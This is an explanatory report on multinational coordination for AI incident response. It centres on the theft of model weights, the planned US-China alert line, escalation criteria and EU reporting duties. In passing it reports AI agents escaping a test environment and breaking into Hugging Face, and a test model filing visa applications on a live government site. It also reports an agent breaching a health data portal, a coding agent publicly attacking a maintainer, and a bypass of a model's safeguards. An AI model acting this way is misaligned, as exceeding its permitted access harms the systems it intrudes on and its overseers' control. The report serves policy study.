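# Multinational Coordination Centres for AI Incident Response and the Problem of Model Weight Leakage

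## What a coordination centre does and why model weights matter to it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes harm or nearly does. A coordination centre is a standing body or channel that receives warnings about such incidents, passes them on and helps several parties act together. Computer security and nuclear arms control have had such centres since the late 1980s. For advanced AI, some of the parts exist, and there are many proposals for the rest.

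Suppose a developer in one country finds signs that someone has copied its newest model. More than a terabyte of data left its network over a few weeks, and servers in a country on another continent now give answers that closely resemble the model's. The developer's security staff do not know who rents those servers. They have never spoken to the hosting company or to that country's cybersecurity agency, and they need help from both tonight. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they recorded other break-ins at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems.

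### Model weights, and what a copy is good for

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer arrives at them by training, which for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the model afterwards is cheap by comparison: software turns a user's text into numbers, combines those with the weights layer by layer, and turns the result back into text. No step of this calls on the developer. Whoever has a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. (A thief would also want the code that describes how the layers fit together, but that is a small file, and skilled engineers could probably reconstruct much of it.)

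Companies tend to keep the size of their closed models secret, so the best guide to how much computing power is needed to run one is open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* has 675 billion weights and runs on a single server of Nvidia's H200 chips, or of older H100s if the user stores the weights in a more compressed form. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is about four times larger, with 2.8 trillion weights according to Nvidia. It uses 104 billion of them at any one step, but all of them normally have to be in memory. At four bits each, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

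Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for production use, which means serving many customers at once, according to the hosting company Northflank. It has published no minimum. Eight of the largest current chips together have enough memory to hold one copy of the model, and a thief who wants it for a dozen operators might need little more. Few individuals could buy such a machine, but a state, a company or a well-funded criminal group could, or might rent one instead.

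By contrast, a developer can monitor and refuse requests to a hosted model, which users reach only through servers the developer controls. Anthropic used this control after the US government ordered it on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The government had learned of a method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It also disputed the grounds for the order, because weaker models could find the same software flaws. Over the next two and a half weeks it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and access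 to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The company also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which lets its staff trace how someone bypassed the safeguards.

The developer could switch the model off, repair it for every user at once and study past misuse, but it can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machine. Bengio and colleagues write that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down published weights, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already saved a copy still has it and doesn't have to install the developer's fixes. Further training can strip out the model's refusals. Stolen weights carry the same risks, and the thief has no reputation or business to protect.

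Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. The classifiers that screen Fable's users are separate systems, so a thief who took only the weights would have something closer to Mythos than to Fable. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on Government.nl, developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down model operations "within their control", which does not cover a stolen copy.

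A stolen copy of a model loses value over time. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, so others may be able to download a comparable model within about a year of a theft. This may be a reason to worry less, but it is also a reason to respond quickly, because most of the extra danger falls in the first months. The gap in a particular skill, such as breaking into computer systems, may also be wider than the average across benchmarks.

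### Theft, leaks, open release and distillation

Weight leakage is the loss of exclusive control over weights that their developer meant to keep closed. An outsider can break in and steal a copy. An insider, meaning an employee or contractor with access, can copy them out for money, under government pressure or out of conviction. An authorised recipient, such as a cloud company that serves the model or a partner that tests it, can pass them on or lose them. Investigators need to know early which of these happened. They look for traces of the intruder after a break-in and check staff access records for unusual entries after an insider leak. If a recipient leaked the weights, the developer's logs may look normal, and the evidence is on another organisation's network, possibly under another country's law.

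Openly released weights are as impossible to recall as leaked ones, but the developer has chosen to release them. There are good reasons to do so, because researchers can then study the model, small companies can adapt it to languages that large developers neglect, and users can run it without sending their data to anyone. The developer also has time to prepare, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or letting auditors test the model before release. The developer of a closed model may have skipped such steps because it relied on controlling access.

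In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, which copies some of the other model's abilities without taking its weights. Just Security describes the technique as well established and often legitimate. In the hostile version, the copier sends a closed model millions of queries, often from proxy accounts that hide who is asking, and trains on the answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of doing this on an industrial scale. In September, three US security agencies named companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3.

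The word "steal" in that headline blurs the difference between distilling a model and copying its weights, which call for different responses. In a distillation campaign, the queries arrive at the developer's own servers, so the developer can spot the accounts and close them, and there is no second copy of the original model to find. In the invented case above, closing accounts would achieve nothing. The developer's staff would first have to find out whether the servers abroad hold their model or a different one trained to imitate it.

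### Sharing, reporting and responding

The developer in that case would want several kinds of help, which are easily confused. The clearest account of the differences is *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

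| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Ongoing | After an event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Many ways | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and the affected parties |

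Information sharing is the continuing, usually voluntary exchange of knowledge about threats and weaknesses. It depends on trust, and members stop sharing once they fear that candour will bring them a penalty or help a competitor. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority that a qualifying event has happened. A law or an agreement usually requires it, so which events get reported depends largely on how the rules define a qualifying event. Incident response means containing an incident, limiting its harm and recovering from it. The developer's technical, legal and security staff lead the response, and they may bring in forensic consultants, outside lawyers and, in serious cases, government agencies.

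The table does not specify a direction for response. Two days after the brief, the Frontier Model Forum's slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, described response as two-way or multi-way. That fits a cross-border case better, because the developer has to tell a foreign host what to look for and the host has to report what it finds.

A body that does one of these jobs well may do another badly, partly because the jobs require opposite arrangements. Companies will admit weaknesses to a group that cannot punish them. They will say less if taking part also triggers a duty to report to a regulator, and the Forum warns against this design. A regulator can compel reports but may have no engineers on duty to act on them. A response team needs people with technical access and the authority to use it at short notice, and a reporting law provides neither. The Forum's members are the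 companies that would have to file reports, which may influence its preference for narrowly defined duties, but its distinction between receiving a report and being able to act on one is still valid.

In the largest incident of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California already had a law requiring developers to report serious incidents, but officials there said this one did not meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

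Earlier information sharing might have alerted the developer with the stolen model to the intruders' methods in time to stop them. A report would inform the developer's own government. Isolating the foreign servers and preserving their contents is response work, which requires a contact in the other country who will answer when called.

### Where the idea comes from

Existing centres in other fields have each solved part of this problem. In 1988, after a self-spreading program crippled much of the early internet, the US defence research agency DARPA set up the first computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team gave people with a security emergency one known place to call. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, has linked such teams across borders since 1990, so a team with a problem abroad can turn to a counterpart it already knows. Information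 Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), which grew out of a 1998 US presidential directive, got competing firms in the same sector to exchange warnings through a body they all trust. The nuclear risk reduction centres, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1987 and opened the following year, showed that adversaries can keep a permanently staffed line for routine notices in fixed formats.

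ISACs already share some AI warnings. The three agencies published their advisory on distillation on 8 September 2026, and two days later WaterISAC, the water sector's centre, posted *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). This is simple information sharing, which doesn't commit anyone to act.

### What exists in December 2026

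No standing multinational centre exists for incidents involving advanced AI. Companies, national governments and pairs of governments have made narrower arrangements, several of which are still unfinished.

The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum have had a voluntary agreement to share safety information since March 2025. All of them belong to American corporate groups, and the Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common severity scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques that bypass a model's safeguards.

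National arrangements go further on paper. In October 2026 a White House task force said that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, after Anthropic reported that a model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The task force then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for such reports, writes Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, and the next day NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incident response. The task force had demanded disclosure before this process existed, and in November Michael was still reporting progress on the reporting standards, according to The Standard's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Between governments, the most notable step is a planned incident line between the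 United States and China, which US officials announced in September, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*.

Everything wider than this is a proposal or a promise to talk:

- On 21 September Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries, by the count in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, urged UN members to explore an international institution for AI safety. Neither the United States nor China joined them.
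- On 13 October about 400 scientists called for an international body that would keep a registry of significant security incidents, a proposal covered in Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).
- Later that month Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a voluntary cross-border pilot for reporting AI failures and near misses. Expert talks are to follow, with no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

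The Paris Declaration of 9 November has the most concrete backing, from nine governments and nine companies. Its signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but they commit only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" when it comes to a joint body. The declaration also mentions an existing international network for AI measurement and evaluation, but gives it the role of making test methods and results comparable rather than handling emergencies.

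Canada, one of the nine governments, has since pressed for more. On 3 December its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said countries need to set something up very quickly. He and the prime minister have been promoting a "global technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. When reporters asked whether the board was confirmed or still theoretical, Solomon replied that Canada was working with its allies, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

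## Who takes part and how the arrangements are built

A warning about a stolen model starts inside the company that developed it. It will probably have to pass through that company's government and then a foreign one to reach a hosting company on another continent.

### The developers' club

The Frontier Model Forum has six members. Four of them founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It is an American non-profit with a small staff and relies heavily on experts from the member companies. Its information-sharing agreement covers weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities, but members face no penalty for withholding information, and the Forum cannot order anyone to do anything.

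If the developer whose model was stolen belonged to the Forum, it could quickly warn five competitors, whose networks the same intruders may also have entered. Members Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the three largest cloud businesses, so if the thief has rented servers from one of them, the host already belongs to the Forum. Otherwise the Forum is of little help abroad, because all its members are American and none are governments.

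### A national centre for AI threats

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed an AI-ISAC, a national centre through which operators of power grids, hospitals, banks and other critical infrastructure would exchange warnings about threats to AI security. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American AI safety institute. Like the existing ISACs, it would only share information. The plan gave no opening date, budget or staff numbers, and the centre appears not to have been set up yet.

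A year later, Hersman (2026) argued in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that the government and the AI companies still had no permanent forum for sharing information about the most dangerous kinds of misuse. She writes that when the government made Anthropic withdraw its new models in June, the two sides had no shared facts to work from and improvised the rules. The ISACs, CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum can all exchange unclassified warnings, but they lack the legal authority, secure computer systems and security-cleared staff to handle intelligence about, for example, a state seeking help with a biological weapon. Hersman therefore proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center", where officials and company staff would analyse such intelligence together. This would fill a gap, but because the centre would rely on secret intelligence, it would need a second, unclassified route for warning a hosting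 company abroad.

National centres matter to international ones because a government can't warn others about an incident its own companies haven't reported to it. The consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home before an alert line between them could work. The American process for this is still unfinished.

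### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the British institute took over as coordinator. The institutes' staff test models together and compare results. The network is not based on a treaty and has no emergency desk, and China is not a member.

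The institutes could still be useful in an emergency. Their engineers have tested many of the leading models, sometimes before release, so they could help judge whether answers from a foreign server match those of a stolen model. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), recommends giving the institutes formal crisis-response mandates in advance, with funding and set conditions for when the mandates apply. But some institutes rely on companies to grant access voluntarily. Companies may be less open with testers who could take charge of them in a crisis, for the same reason they hold back from groups that pass information to a regulator.

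South-East Asian governments established a regional version, the ASEAN AI Safety Network, while Malaysia chaired ASEAN in 2025. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told a panel at the India AI summit in February 2026 that standards have no effect until a country has an agency that can enforce them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). An alert also has no effect if no agency in the receiving country can act on it.

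### The line between Washington and Beijing

The most important new arrangement is the alert line between the United States and China, which has already had a false start. After Xi Jinping met President Biden in Woodside, California, in 2023, the two governments held talks in Switzerland the following year. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). In November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but it did not seem very interested. That changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability,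 alarmed officials in both capitals.

Days after Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks. Karson and Koh recount this in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a design for an alert line that they published after the summit.

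By July, officials were aiming to hold the talks in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, reports that each side's trade negotiators were now coordinating the AI talks, which explains why a treasury secretary was leading them. The trade teams already met often, which made them a stable channel. But they also deal with tariffs and market access, so a government may be tempted to give up progress on safety in exchange for something else it wants.

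On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to AP's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). The proposal left out export controls on chips, the subject that had derailed the Swiss talks. China had not yet said whether it would accept when *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the offer the next day.

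Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced an agreement at the end of it. China's version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House fact sheet has the same two parts but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other.

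The White House quickly limited the agreement's scope. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

A week after the summit, Bessent still spoke of the line as a future plan. According to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), he said he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. He may have meant the detailed procedure, in which case the two governments had agreed in September to have a line but not on how it would work. His talks with He had covered AI agents that escape control and non-state actors who use AI for cyber or biological attacks.

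On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the US and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

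As far as the public record shows, the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added nothing to the alert line. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it mentions neither the line nor the round of dialogue due that month. Trump announced "joint guardrails" without giving details, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That would be a significant commitment, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains it.

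There has been no published progress on the AI line in early December either. By comparison, the two defence ministries held a two-day working group on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a maritime safety group met in Shanghai later that month. But the ministries were making slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi will have another chance to settle the AI line when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

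Several basic facts about the line are still unpublished:

- which events call for an alert, and how serious they have to be
- which office in each capital sends and receives alerts, and whether it has technical staff on duty at night
- what an alert contains, and who may see it
- what the receiving government has to do next, if anything

In the case of the stolen model, the developer's head of security would not know whom in Washington to ask to use the line. Even if the message reached Beijing, no public rule or agreement requires anyone there to inspect a server.

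### How researchers would build it

Karson and Koh work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They start from what existing lines can't do. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, none of the current lines has AI specialists on it, and calls on older hotlines have gone unanswered in past crises. Their alternative follows seven principles:

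- It has only two members, because the United States and China lead in AI and every further member adds delay and another political agenda.
- It is narrow in scope and in regular use, so that staff exchange technical information in quiet times and know each other before an emergency.
- It is voluntary and carries only communication, with no enforceable commitments.
- It covers shared dangers such as malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors and theft by third parties. Hostile acts that one side attributes to the other's government go elsewhere.
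- Both governments formally recognise it and provide for its renewal.
- Civilian agencies run it, since governments are especially likely to cut military contacts during a quarrel.
- It can take on more tasks or members later.

In the United States, the State Department could lead with support from CAISI. The department already runs the American end of the nuclear risk reduction centres, and CAISI is the government's main contact with AI developers. An AI centre could have a director from State and a deputy from CAISI, much as the nuclear centre pairs a diplomat with a military officer. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and has the technical knowledge that the ministry lacks. Alternatively, the Cyberspace Administration could lead. It is both a Communist Party organ and a state body, and Karson and Koh would want it to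 take part as a state body.

They also propose three tiers that determine when and how the two sides use the line. The post doesn't detail the tiers, but it bases them on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between sharing, reporting and responding, so the tiers may range from routine exchanges, to notice that something has happened, to contact during a live emergency. At every tier, staff would stick to technical facts and not discuss blame.

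That last rule would help the developer with the stolen model. Nobody yet knows who is renting the servers, and the American side could describe what it has seen without accusing anyone. But the line covers theft by a criminal group and not by the Chinese state, and investigators may need weeks to tell which it was. The line would be open at the start of such a case and might close once the evidence pointed to the state.

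The design also depends on both governments being about equally worried. Otherwise one of them can demand concessions for taking part, as China has done with earlier arrangements. Karson and Koh see the two sides' fears converging. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has warned of technology slipping out of control. Bessent said that China became more worried after its own Kimi model sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from official plans and from a negotiator with an interest in sounding hopeful. A real alert that embarrassed one of the governments would be a much better test.

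Like the design, the September agreement has two members and apparently carries only messages. The risks Bessent discussed with He are also on the researchers' list. The main visible difference is the host. The Treasury has better access to the president than most departments, but the State Department has decades of experience running a permanently staffed desk for exchanges with a rival. It would probably make sense for the Treasury to hand the daily work to the State Department after the negotiations.

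### Proposals for a world body

At the India summit in February, the former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe asked a panel of ministers and officials whether an international incident-response centre should be a priority. Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, replied that its common framework for reporting AI incidents could evolve into one, Digital Watch reports. The OECD already has staff and a reporting format to build on, but a response centre would also need a team that can help contain incidents. Neither speaker settled who would pay for the centre or what powers it would have.

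Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on much before something goes badly wrong. The United States would rather regulate its companies itself, if at all, and China will not let outsiders inspect model weights. They expect a crisis to break the deadlock, as the 2008 financial crash did for banking rules. They want negotiators to draft treaties in advance, in modules that fit different kinds of emergency, and to leave the hardest questions about enforcement for later. Their precedent is an American-led amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The amendment was fully drafted years before governments adopted it in 2016.

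They would also use bodies that already exist. The Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and the UN's digital technology office could write procedures for cross-border incidents. This is sensible preparation, though a crisis does not always lead to cooperation. By their own account, Covid-19 affected every country but left few lasting arrangements for cooperation, because governments blamed each other and the World Health Organization could not make anyone comply.

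The scientists' open letter of October 2026 has 406 signatories. The registry they want would help others learn from a theft, but it would do little to help during one.

The G7 has discussed Canada's proposal for a technology stability board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board that the G20 set up in 2009. The financial board has a secretariat in Basel and brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from about two dozen countries. Its decisions are not legally binding, and its members mostly watch for risks and agree on standards. A close copy for AI would therefore need a separate emergency desk. China belongs to the financial board but not to the G7, so a technology board limited to the G7 would leave out the second-largest AI power.

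### Few members or many

A small group can act faster and keep secrets more easily. Two governments can agree on a form and a phone number without a conference, while large forums work by consensus, which Wilkinson and colleagues consider too slow for an emergency. An alert about stolen weights reveals that a copy exists and perhaps how the thief got in, and each additional recipient could leak that information. Since the United States and China make most of the leading models, a line between them would also cover many of the likely sources of incidents.

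But an incident may involve a country outside the US-China hotline. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centres outside China, and that the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on this in November. A thief could do the same and run a stolen model in a third country. Other incidents have already reached such countries. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and a US-China hotline would not have helped Australia.

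Countries that had a say in the rules may also be more willing to help. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told the India panel that small states cannot dictate the rules for AI systems made elsewhere. If such a state hosts the servers, it will have to decide quickly whether to seize a local company's equipment at a foreign government's request. It has more reason to agree if it helped write the procedure and can expect the same help in return.

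The two approaches can work side by side. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest using large meetings to settle common terms and limits, which diplomats can then rely on in private talks during a crisis. The US-China line could carry the most sensitive alerts while a wider group kept something more modest, such as an up-to-date list of technical contacts in every country with large data centres. FIRST has long done something similar for computer security teams. A contact list would not require agreement between Washington and Beijing, and it might be of more immediate use than a treaty to the developer whose model was stolen.

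The main forms compare as follows in early December 2026.

| Form | Members | Host | Mandate | Legal force | Staff | Does it work today? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' club (Frontier Model Forum) | Six companies in American groups | Its own non-profit | Sharing threats and safety knowledge | Voluntary agreement | Small team plus company experts | Yes, for sharing |
| National AI-ISAC | US infrastructure operators and agencies | Department of Homeland Security (planned) | Warnings about AI security threats | None specified | Not published | Apparently still a plan |
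| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at launch | British institute coordinates | Joint testing and comparable methods | No treaty | Staff of the national institutes | Yes, for testing but not emergencies |
| Two-country alert line | United States and China | Not published; Treasury led the American talks | Alerts about serious AI incidents | Political agreement | Not published | Agreed, with no sign yet of operation |
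| World body | Varies by proposal | OECD, UN or a new board | Registry, standards or response | None yet | None | No |

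## What sets off a report and an international alert

A coordination centre may not learn that a model was stolen, because the warning has to pass from the developer to its government and then to a foreign partner, and either step can fail. The developer's lawyers may conclude that no law requires a report, or the office that receives one may lack the authority to send it abroad. California's reporting law lets state officials forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments, so a warning would probably have to go through Washington. The European Union has a more direct route. Under its AI Act, the European Commission and member states can share confidential information with outside countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an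 AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

Several laws already govern the developer's report. There are no agreed criteria yet for taking an incident from national to international handling.

### A test for going international

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed proposal in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They collected 27 candidate criteria from AI laws, incident databases and fields such as public health and nuclear safety, and kept eight. An assessor applies the eight in order to reach one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means mobilising an international response. "Alert" means sending other countries information or offering them help. "Discard" means no international action, though the country concerned may still have a lot to do.

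1. Was AI a factor in causing the incident? Assessors also record whether their confidence is high, medium or low. If it is low, they keep the case open and look for more evidence.
2. Is the system within scope? Many laws exempt military and national security uses, but this proposal has no exemptions.
3. Is it one of three emergencies? The first is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is the theft of a model's weights, if the model without its safeguards would make misuse significantly easier and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained. The third is a system that its developer can't be sure of correcting or shutting down. Any of these means escalating at once, whether or not anyone has come to harm.
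4. Is the incident part of a pattern? Assessors look for recent incidents with the same root cause and judge their combined harm. They look back about 30 days if the systems share a technical component, 60 if they share a type of use or user, and 90 if different models show the same behaviour.
5. Has it caused severe harm? There are ten categories, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms, and five levels of severity. Level 4 or 5 in any one category means escalating.
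6. Is the harm crossing borders? Assessors escalate if they have confirmed harm in two or more countries. They also escalate if harm is spreading abroad and either needs containing there or is irreversible. If it is spreading abroad but neither of these applies, they send an alert.
7. Will permanent harm in one country have consequences in others, even though the incident itself is over? If so, they escalate.
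8. Was it a near miss? If it could have reached level 4 and the same fault may exist in other developers' systems or in other countries, they send an alert. Otherwise they discard it.

The case of the stolen model would end at the third step, because the developer knows from its own testing what the model can do without safeguards, and nobody can confirm containment while the copy is on a stranger's servers. However, the first step should be reworded. If human hackers steal the weights, no AI system caused the incident, so an assessor who takes the question literally would discard the case before reaching the step meant for it. Asking whether AI was a cause or a target would fix this.

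Gomez and colleagues justify escalating before harm occurs on three grounds: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. The third ground applies especially well to theft. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the developer who first sees such a danger is unlikely to see the harm that follows. The thief runs the copy elsewhere, so the developer's logs don't record what it does.

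### Ten incidents, none of them a theft

The team tried the test on ten real incidents, along with variants of each. Five came out as cases to escalate:

- a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries
- sexualised fake images from xAI's Grok, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour
- psychological harm to people who use chatbots heavily
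- an influence campaign by Russian military intelligence
- a network of more than 280 websites that planted pro-Kremlin disinformation for AI models to learn from

Two incidents led to alerts. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

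The team discarded the remaining three. One was an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had established that AI played a part. Another was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to pick targets. The third was a school shooting in Canada, where OpenAI had flagged the attacker's violent chats but allegedly didn't alert the authorities. AI might have helped prevent that shooting, but it didn't cause it.

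None of the ten cases was a theft of weights, because there was no publicly confirmed theft to include. The trigger that matters most for the stolen model therefore remains untested on a real case. The test worked best on single, datable events in which investigators could trace the AI system's role, and a theft is at least a single, datable event.

The results also suggest that two assessors could disagree. The team discarded the Israeli case as military, although its own second step contains no exemptions. It explains the Grok result in one place by the combined severity of the images and in another by their spread across borders. Such inconsistencies are understandable in a first attempt, but in an emergency they could lead one government to escalate a case that another discards. The team also chose the incidents and graded its own criteria. It recommends joint exercises with outside participants.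 A good exercise would give officials in several countries the same case files and compare their answers.

### What a trigger needs underneath it

The exercise found that triggers depend on two other layers. The bottom layer is the data people need to see an event, and the next is the definitions they need to know what to look for. Only with both in place can they use a trigger to decide what to do. Gomez and colleagues conclude that governments should build the lower layers first, or they will end up with rules that look complete but can't be used.

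It is hard to set a trigger for psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Other companies measure different things, the severity scales don't suit this kind of harm, and it has no starting date. If any harm triggered an alert, the alert would be permanent. Gomez and colleagues suggest responding to an abnormal rise instead, as banks do with fraud losses.

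Theft is easier to define, but different organisations hold the evidence. The developer has the network logs that show the copying. Months later, a hospital or police force in another country may have evidence of an attack but no reason to link it to a particular model. Only someone who receives both can connect the two, which is perhaps the best argument for having a centre.

Part of the sixth step, judging whether the affected country can cope by itself, also depends on data that nobody has collected. Assessors can't work this out in the middle of an emergency. The 196 parties to the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations report on their own readiness every year, using 35 indicators, but no such survey exists for AI incidents.

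### Reporting duties in Europe

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models* reproduces the text). The article sets no number of days. The Act defines a serious incident by its results:

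- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list does not include the theft of a model. Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, with a general deadline of 15 days, according to Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws*. That duty applies to particular applications of AI. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover the model developers' duty.

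The deadlines for model developers are in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but developers can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer that has signed the Code must send a first report within:

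- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

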